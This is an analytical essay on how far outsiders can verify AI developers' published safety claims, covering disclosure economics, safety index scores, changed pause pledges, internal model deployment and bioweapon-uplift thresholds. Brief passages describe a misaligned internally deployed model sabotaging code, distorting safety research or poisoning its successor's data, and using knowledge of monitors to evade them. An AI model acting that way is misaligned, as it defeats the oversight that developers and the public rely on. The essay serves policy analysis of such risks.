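# What outsiders can verify about AI developers' safety and weapons-relevant work

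## What a published claim can and cannot tell an outsider

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They also publish documents about the dangers of these models, describing the tests they ran, the results, and the safeguards they added. Several have also announced work for armed forces. Most of this is voluntary disclosure, meaning information that a developer chooses to publish or whose content it largely decides. Customers, insurers, legislators and anyone a model might seriously harm often have little other information.

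Suppose a developer publishes a familiar kind of claim: "We tested the model for help with biological weapons and found no meaningful uplift." Uplift is the field's word for what a model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and a textbook. A reader with an ordinary account can question the model and see whether it refuses. Its answers are evidence about the public product's safeguards that week, but poor evidence about what the model could do without them. The reader cannot learn which tests the developer ran, how many, with what sort of people, or how much help it would have counted as meaningful. The developer could publish the same sentence even if the model had done alarmingly well on one test out of ten.

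Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in general terms in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the result would hold elsewhere and whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or would supply audits, so they have some interest in the conclusion, but the invented sentence suggests that they are right.

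They also distinguish between verification, evaluation and audits. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, an independent body does both, verifying the company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against a standard, with secure access to information that the company does not publish. A researcher who puts two hundred dangerous questions to a public chatbot is evaluating it, but she has not verified the developer's claim. An inspector who reads the developer's test logs may verify the claim without measuring anything new. Neither has done an audit. Audits also differ in depth, which Brundage and colleagues grade on four assurance levels.

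"Weapons-relevant work" covers two activities. Developers test what their models could add to biological, chemical, nuclear or digital weapons, and try to limit it. They also supply models to armed forces and intelligence services. A company can restrict its models' help with virology and seek defence contracts without contradicting itself. The evidence for each activity also differs, because the company holds the records of its own tests, while a government has its own copy of a contract. Both activities involve dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. A model that helps design a vaccine may also help with a pathogen, and one that summarises shipping reports for a retailer can do so for a navy.

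### Kinds of evidence, by the developer's control over them

A press release gives the developer the most control. The company chooses whether to issue it, when, and in what words, and readers don't expect a methods section. The developer also writes the system card, a report published with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer has slightly less control over this text, because readers can compare this year's card with last year's and notice that a test is missing. A risk report is a periodic argument about how much risk a developer's models pose, including unreleased ones. The developer still picks the evidence, but a critic can look for weak steps in the argument even without the underlying data.

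Third-party assessment means any examination of a model or developer by an outside body, whatever its access. It gives the outsider some control over what is published, though less than its name on the report might suggest. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant inside access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. A contract may include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove information from what the outsider publishes. Some evaluators now work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, but this changes what they can see more than what they may publish. Even so, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and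 the developers then addressed them.

Developers do not write the records that other people release. Governments publish contracts and purchase notices, courts publish filings, and victims of an incident publish their own accounts. But the people who write these records have other purposes, so a purchase notice may give a price and a date but no description of what the software does. Developers have the least control over leaks and testimony, which they can try to deter but cannot edit. A leaker still chooses which memos to copy, and readers cannot ask her for the rest.

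This order ranks sources by how much control the developer has over them, not by how accurate they are. A system card may be entirely accurate, and a leaked memo may be an abandoned draft. A favourable statement is weaker evidence when the developer controls what is published, because it would probably have published something favourable anyway. The reverse holds for unfavourable statements, so a company's admission in its own press release that a safeguard failed is stronger evidence than the same allegation from a rival.

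### True, complete, and about the right risk

Whatever the document, there are three separate questions to settle. Is the claim true? Is it complete? Does it cover the risk that matters?

The sentence about biological weapons could be true but incomplete if the developer ran ten tests and summarised nine. It could also be true and complete but still miss the danger if every test concerned written advice to amateurs, when the real worry was a trained virologist with a laboratory or a version of the model that only the company's own staff use. Claims about military work can fall short in the same ways. A developer may truthfully announce that its contract forbids a certain use, even though another clause allows exceptions. Or the ban may apply to the developer's own product but not cover a contractor who builds on top of it.

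Verification, in the narrow sense above, establishes only whether the claim is true. Completeness is harder to check, because the checker must show that the files contain nothing else important, which means looking in places the claim doesn't mention. Whether a disclosure covers the right risk is partly a matter of judgement, and requires some standard for what the developer should have examined. One way to get this wrong is to examine a part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and a company's governance, and that a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. Even a flawless test of a released model would not address harm from a model that customers never use.

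### Why silence ought to be bad news

An old and rather optimistic argument holds that outsiders need not worry much about incomplete disclosure. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller could mislead customers by keeping quiet. His example is a seller of closed boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may be silent or vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost. A buyer who hears "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, and a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

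*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The buyer therefore always reaches the same estimate as with the full data, and the salesman conceals nothing that would change it.

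*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin 2010) describes a process economists call unraveling. The best firm discloses its quality to stand apart from the rest, which gives the second-best firm the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm is silent. If AI safety worked like this, a reader could treat every missing test as a failed one, and developers would anticipate that and publish without being compelled. But the paper lists eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong, and AI safety does not fit four of them well: quality runs along a single well-defined scale, sellers fully know their own quality, disclosure is costless, and buyers draw the right inference from silence.

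### Where the argument breaks

The failures are easier to see in a toy example with made-up numbers. A safety test has 60 scenarios, and a model's score is the number it handles safely. Readers initially think every score from 0 to 60 is equally likely, and the developer wants them to believe the score is high. If the developer can publish a checkable score for free, and readers know it has a score, the apples argument applies and every developer publishes.

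Now suppose that publishing a score hurts a developer as much as having readers believe the score is five points lower. A developer with a score of 10 who publishes ends up with the equivalent of a 5. If every developer below 10 stays silent, readers will assume a silent developer has that group's average score, which is also 5, so a developer at 10 does equally well either way. Developers publish only if they score above 10, and readers therefore take a model that scored 1 for a 5. Dranove and Jin credit the general result, that only sellers above some threshold disclose, to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982).

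AI developers have stronger reasons than printing costs to leave details out of what they publish. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A threat model describes who might do the harm and by what steps, so those details could help someone plan an attack. Publication could also reveal trade secrets. These are respectable reasons for silence, but a reader faced with a blank section can't tell whether the missing details are dangerous or merely embarrassing. She has to guess how harmful disclosure would be, whereas in the toy case she knew the penalty was five points.

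The argument also fails when readers do not know whether the developer has the information. Milgrom pointed out that his result assumes the buyer can check both facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, addressed the related puzzle of why company managers often withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In the model that economists took from his work, some managers have news and others have none, and a manager with none cannot prove it.

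In the toy case, suppose publication is free again, three developers in four have run the test, and no developer can prove that it hasn't. Developers with scores above 20 now publish, and those with scores below 20 stay silent so that they seem untested. A quarter of all developers are silent because they never ran the test, and their models would average 30. Another quarter are silent because they scored below 20, and their models average 10. Readers who reason perfectly therefore estimate a silent developer's score at 20. A model that scored 4 then looks better than it is, even though everyone has acted rationally and nobody has lied.

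This seems to me the failure that fits AI best, at least for new dangers for which no standard test exists.

A developer can keep the question open indefinitely with a phrase such as "evaluations are continuing". Compelling disclosure is one remedy, but Dranove and Jin cite work showing that when information is costly to acquire, a duty to publish it can lead sellers to gather less. A drug company, for example, may limit its studies of side effects because it would have to release them. Paying an intermediary to certify quality may not fully inform outsiders either. In the model of *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a certifier maximises profit when only a fraction of sellers learn their own quality, and disclosure to the market stays partial.

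Both of these failures involve published statements that can be checked, but many cannot be. The introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of direct communication into two families. In those that follow Grossman and Milgrom, people can withhold information but not lie, while in those that follow Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), nothing stops the informed side from distorting the truth. Sobel and Crawford found that the informed side in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and that its messages can be more informative the closer its interests are to the listener's.

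In the toy case, suppose the developer wants readers to believe a score five points above the true one, and dislikes errors in either direction equally. Then at most two messages are credible, "below 20" and "above 20". A developer whose true score is exactly 20 would like readers to believe 25. The lower message leads them to believe 10 and the higher one 40. Both are 15 points off, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. If it wanted to exaggerate by 15 points or more, no message would carry any information. Within the model, readers should also ignore a developer that wants the highest possible rating whatever the truth.

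The risk of lawsuits and lost reputation deters companies from lying outright, but vague claims are hard to disprove. Grossman's example of an uncheckable statement is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim of "no meaningful uplift" is nearly as hard to check unless the developer also publishes what it would have counted as meaningful. For goods whose quality is hard to check, Grossman suggested a warranty against a failure that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. A warranty would help little with weapons, because the failure may be a disaster that no refund can repair.

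Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports exactly that many, choosing the most favourable. A careful buyer who knows that other facts exist can still infer that they are no better than the worst one reported. But few buyers are so careful. In laboratory experiments that Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders who could choose whether to reveal private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports get very little such feedback, since most never learn what a report left out.

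### How far a favourable report should move a reader

The following numbers, again illustrative, show the effect of the developer's control. They treat "safe" as yes or no, although safety comes in degrees. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that a model is safe. A favourable report appears 95% of the time if the model is safe, and still appears 70% of the time if it is unsafe, because the developer chooses the tests. The developer can reach 70% by picking tests that the model is likely to pass, without falsifying anything.

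Picture 1,000 such models, half of them safe. The 500 safe ones yield 475 favourable reports and the 500 unsafe ones yield 350. Of the 825 favourable reports, 475 concern safe models, so by Bayes' rule:

P(safe | favourable) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 58%

The report raises the reader's belief that the model is safe by eight points. If an independent tester chose the tests, and this cut the share of unsafe models that get favourable reports from 70% to 20%, there would be only 100 favourable reports on unsafe models, compared with 475 on safe ones. A favourable report would then raise the reader's belief to 475 out of 575, or about 83%, even if its wording were identical to the first report's.

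The reader's starting belief also matters. A sceptic who began by giving a 20% chance that the model is safe would rise to about 25% on the developer's report and to about 54% on the independent one. The developer's control over the tests weakens its favourable reports as evidence far more than its unfavourable ones. In this example, the developer publishes an unfavourable report for 5% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so a reader who began at 50% should drop to about 14% after seeing one.

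A developer might make up the difference by publishing more reports. Five favourable reports of the weaker sort would bring the reader to about 82%, but only if they were independent of one another. If a company reuses its tests and staff from one report to the next, its five reports are closer to one report published five times.

The 20% chance that an unsafe model gets a favourable report also depends on how the tester was chosen. Dranove and Jin describe the bond market, where issuers select and pay the agency that rates them, and cite work showing that ratings can be biased as a group even if every agency's own estimate is unbiased, because sellers shop around and disclose selectively. Suppose a developer quietly hires three testers, each as good as the one above and each making its errors independently, and publishes any favourable report it receives. An unsafe model now gets at least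 one favourable report about 49% of the time, and a reader who knows how the report was obtained should put the chance that the model is safe at only 67%. With five testers that chance falls to about 60%, hardly better than with the developer's own report.

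## Safety reports and frameworks, as scored by outside readers

Several groups without inside access now use checklists to compare what developers publish, mainly system cards and safety frameworks. A system card covers one existing model. In a safety framework, which mostly concerns future models, the developer states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do if a model reached them.

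A typical system card covers a model's tests and safeguards, its intended uses, some internal governance, and how the model measured against the company's thresholds for help with weapons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview while the model was still unreleased, and reported a large jump in its hacking ability. It also disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the model for misalignment (goals or behaviour its makers did not intend) before giving its own staff wide access. OpenAI said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. Outsiders could hardly have guessed these details and must rely on the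 developers' word for them.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), frameworks are supposed to work as if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company stops developing or deploying the model until they do. Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews them and advises the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, similar reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and a separate trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life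 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, but wanted numerical thresholds in place of verbal ones.

### Scoring the promises

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of the twelve that did. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed all of them. A criterion that the company never mentions scores 0%, one that it partly addresses 25%, and one that it covers in substantial detail 75%. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as "we will". The team published the relevant quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 pairs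 of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees can say exactly where.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The benchmark holds a young industry to standards that nuclear engineers have had decades to develop, and SaferAI admits that it is aspirational. So SaferAI also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best promise that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median, though it doesn't follow that one company could easily adopt all those promises at once. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not already on their list.

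SaferAI discloses that it has an interest in the results, because it helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Its results do not give a reliable trend over time, because its 2024 round also counted system cards and research papers.

### Scoring the disclosures

Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety. Its 100 indicators range from training data and energy use to whistleblower protection, and one is whether a company discloses the five largest government contracts for its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered this third edition in October,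 when it was still the current one.

The 17-point fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024, overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, explains that many indicators were replaced and others were made harder to meet. The index also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low (32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney). The other nine companies averaged about 49, which is still below 58, though the 2024 average also included companies that have since left the index.

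Still, some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven went down, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but did not do so for its 2025 model. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those approached agreed to write a transparency report for the index, down from 74%, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves.

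Companies usually published results from capability and risk tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap may raise a model's score even if the model is no more capable.

### Scoring the conduct, as far as outsiders can see it

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index comes closest to judging whole companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades. The table compares the results with those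 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Scores are on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B to C+ | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B to C+ | C+, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+, unchanged | C+ to C |
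| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D to D+ | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ to F | D-, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D to F | F to D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D to D- | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D to F | F, unchanged |

Mistral, new to the index, came last with 0.33. The average score of the other eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta improved. The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI lost only three hundredths of a point but dropped from a C+ to a C, so the letter grades make its decline look bigger than it was.

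Grades fell most clearly in risk assessment, the domain that covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, where six of the eight developers got a lower grade. The grades don't show whether the developers tested less thoroughly or the experts expected more of them because the models had become more dangerous in the meantime.

A few of the indicators also reward agreement with the institute. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could do neither and still test its models very carefully.

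The three indices are not fully independent. The institute took its framework indicators, and some of the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, although the institute's own experts did the grading. The two also rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit promises, while the institute's experts, who also looked at research and testing, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

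### What a score measures

SaferAI's criteria score what companies write in their frameworks, so two companies that promise yearly outside audits in identical words would get the same score even if only one held them. A third company that held the audits but didn't mention them in its framework would score zero for them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also acknowledge that a company can get credit for defining a danger threshold clearly even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything.

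Anthropic scored 75% for its promise of roughly annual outside reviews. Under the terms of that promise, the reviews would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written every report its policy required without checking whether any of them was correct.

The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company can get full marks for publishing risk tests even if the results are terrible. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct, but it says it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its index also uses some outside evidence, such as press reports and outside benchmarks of released models, but for most of what happens inside a company, the experts rely on the company's own account.

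So these scores mostly measure whether a company addressed a topic and how specifically. That is useful because critics can hold a company to "we will stop if the model passes this test" but not to "we take safety seriously." Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a company can earn a high score with good drafting. SaferAI found that seven of twelve companies mention no internal audit. At best, those companies have one but didn't disclose it.

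According to an old economic argument, the best firms will disclose everything to stand apart. IBM roughly fit this prediction, with 95 points on the transparency index, but five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, the big developers will probably publish about as much as one another, whatever they know about their own safety.

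### Missing reports and changed promises

A promise to publish is one of the few that outsiders can check without help, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not done so when SaferAI did its scoring. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results.

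xAI's draft framework named specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had an innocent reason, such as discovering that the thresholds were badly chosen. But critics could see the problem only because the draft had contained a number, so a company that never publishes one avoids this kind of criticism.

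Anthropic's revision is the most discussed. The company had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this unconditional pledge in version 3, in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

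There is a reasonable argument for such a condition, because if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and the world may be no safer. But the condition makes verification much harder. Under the old pledge, a critic needed to know what the model could do and how good the safeguards were. Now she also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on rivals' unreleased models and which Anthropic itself may not know.

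The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if the other leading developers, in both America and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None of these developers has said what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

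Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although Anthropic dropped the pledge in that time and the reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The domain has four indicators, and the new policy may well be better on other points, but someone who looked only at the grade would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger. SaferAI's top score is also out of date, because it belongs to the version of the policy that Anthropic replaced.

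Stelling and colleagues would like companies to publish a log of changes with a reason for each. Outsiders can compare versions if somebody kept the old one, but they can't tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment unless the company explains the change.

### The models that work inside the company

A system card usually appears when a model goes on sale, but a company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then. Anthropic said that staff had widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development. Some models may never go on sale, so a report timed to the public release would never appear. The lack of timely reports on internal use seems to be the largest omission in the public record.

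The omission matters because a misaligned or compromised model deployed internally could slip exploitable flaws into code, distort safety research or poison the data that trains its successor. A chatbot that misbehaves with a customer has far fewer ways to do lasting damage. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it helps to write training code, generate training data, run evaluations or maintain the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

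The paper lists questions in four categories: what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards surround them, and who governs their use. Some call for numbers, such as the share of internal computing that goes to these models, or how long they typically run without a human steering them. Others are about which uses the company prohibits and whether it has tried to get a model to fool the company's monitors. The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. For companies unwilling to answer the full list, the authors pick four questions they think offer a lot of benefit for little burden. The table shows these four beside the closest public statements among the paper's examples.

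| Priority question | Nearest public statement |
|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond? | OpenAI has described how it monitors internal coding agents and which teams handle problems |
| How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones? | Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability before release, and an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from using it |
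| What safeguards apply to internal models? | OpenAI's account of its monitoring; Anthropic's 24-hour test before wide internal use |
| What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | OpenAI's remark that researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a training run, which gives no proportion |

Developers have therefore said something relevant to every question, but mostly in one-off remarks about a single model or system. The statements beside the fourth question are the least substantial, though answers to it would probably tell outsiders the most. Suppose a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in January and 40% in July. Outsiders could see that humans were losing track of the codebase, and ask what had replaced them, without understanding the code themselves. A fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't show this, because staff might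 work faster with careful review or with none.

A quarterly report would still be the company's own account, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify it. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since new laws in California and elsewhere put safety claims on a written record that could later prove false. This seems too hopeful, because a written record helps expose a lie only if other evidence contradicts it, and such evidence is scarcest for internal deployment. The record helps even less when a report is true but omits awkward facts.

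### Testing the reasons for withholding

Developers have several reasons for keeping such details private, some stronger than others. Security is the most straightforward. If a company publishes the design of its monitoring system, an intruder or a misaligned model could use the description to get around it. But this reason applies to little beyond the design of a safeguard. An attacker gains little from learning that a monitor exists and that staff tried for a month to fool it. Security is also a weak reason not to show the design to selected outsiders in confidence. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let British and American government testers attack non-public versions of their filters, which has made the filters stronger.

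Publishing how a developer divides its computing power could also expose trade secrets. A sudden shift towards internal work could reveal a new training run months before the product appears. It might also alarm rivals into speeding up their own automated research, which would make everyone less safe. The paper suggests delaying publication, publishing rough or normalised figures, or giving exact figures only to regulators and evaluators under confidentiality agreements. A delay of a few months would matter little to the public, because the figure is mainly useful as a trend.

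The danger of misuse justifies withholding the details of weapons tests, but not threat scenarios in general, because Meta and xAI already publish some. For instance, Meta describes a fully automated break-in at a well-defended corporate network and names the capabilities a model would need for it.

The three reasons correctly predict some of the missing details. Companies in the transparency index were most secretive about training data and computing power, as one would expect if they feared competitors. They may also fear lawsuits, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. But SaferAI found equally large gaps in information that seems unlikely to help a terrorist or a competitor. For example, eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

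Embarrassment or simple neglect would better explain gaps of this kind. Charnock and colleagues discuss embarrassment and concede that their remedies cannot remove it. A summary can hide a weak safeguard from the public, but a regulator who reads the full version will still see the weakness. They also warn that companies under pressure to publish might examine themselves less closely, as a drug company might limit its studies of side effects. That risk is a reason to have outsiders examine the companies instead.

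Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly focused on information that companies share privately. Private sharing answers most objections about security and trade secrets, but the public then has to rely on the people given access and on how freely they may speak afterwards. SaferAI scored twelve companies on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored zero.

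## Claims about what models could add to weapons

Outsiders can check claims about uplift better for some weapons than for others. For cyber attack, a tester can build a dummy company network, let the model attack it and count the successes. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a real biological or chemical weapon, so developers rely on quizzes, expert opinion and harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. For nuclear weapons, even the test questions are secret.

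### Two thresholds for biology and chemistry

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, the company treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from three weeks earlier, defines both more fully. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons. In practice, this means a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

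Anthropic's "yes" on CB-1 is an admission, but it does not mean anyone has shown Claude helping a science graduate build a weapon. Anthropic says it first switched on stronger protections in 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out such help. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but later in the card it says full confidence is difficult and the test results suggest the model "may cross" the threshold. Once a developer concedes this much, public safety depends on its filters, which can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure.

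The favourable claim, the "no" on CB-2, depends on a threshold that Anthropic had reworded by May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists it as an "updated threshold". The change matters because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. In June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that it fell short of CB-2. Those two judgements would have been harder to defend together under the old wording.

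### What a reader would need to check the "no"

Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. To check the claim, a reader therefore has to go back to Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic published the following.

| What a reader would need | What Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 |
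|---|---|
| A definition of the threshold | A definition in words, with no number attached |
| The version of the model in each test | Mostly an earlier version without safeguards for the human-run tests, and the final version for the automated CB-2 tests |
| The number of experts and their ratings | A chart of individual ratings and a scoring guide, with three chemistry experts |
| Scores beside human results | Yes, for several automated tests |
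| The tasks and the model's answers | General descriptions of the tasks |
| The reasoning from results to verdict | A judgement that names four weaknesses, including weak novel ideas and poor strategic judgement |
| An outside check of the verdict | None disclosed |

This account gives much more detail than the phrase "no meaningful uplift", and some of it is awkward for Anthropic. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. With so few chemists, adding one more could easily have changed the overall result.

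Another exercise tested the idea behind CB-2 more directly. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, both say the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

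This sounds close to a model substituting for specialists. The answer is still "no" partly because CB-2 is about the world's leading specialists, and a doctorate in plant disease doesn't make someone one of them. A defensive plan for a crop is also some way from a working weapon. Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if the two specialist teams had placed first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

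The model's mistakes are better support for the "no". Reviewers saw optimistic first plans, figures that turned out to be guesses, and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model rarely proposed new ideas. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, so the teams that most needed an expert would be the least able to notice bad advice.

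Automated tests helped less with the decision on CB-2. On a virology quiz that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, passing Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. These results count towards CB-1. But a model can beat experts on a quiz and still give advice that would fail in a laboratory, so the CB-2 decision depends on the opinions of a few people.

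### Outside readers and outside reviewers

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic, based on the public evidence, that the model probably falls short of CB-2. This support is useful, but it is limited because Anthropic selected that evidence. The reviewers estimate that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts.

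The reviewers also suspect that an automated test on designing RNA sequences understated the model's ability. Human participants had been told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (units of text), which the reviewers price at $50. They put a human specialist's wage at $150 to $250 an hour, so the human effort was worth $300 to $750. Anthropic could find out whether a bigger budget would raise the model's score by rerunning the test with several budgets.

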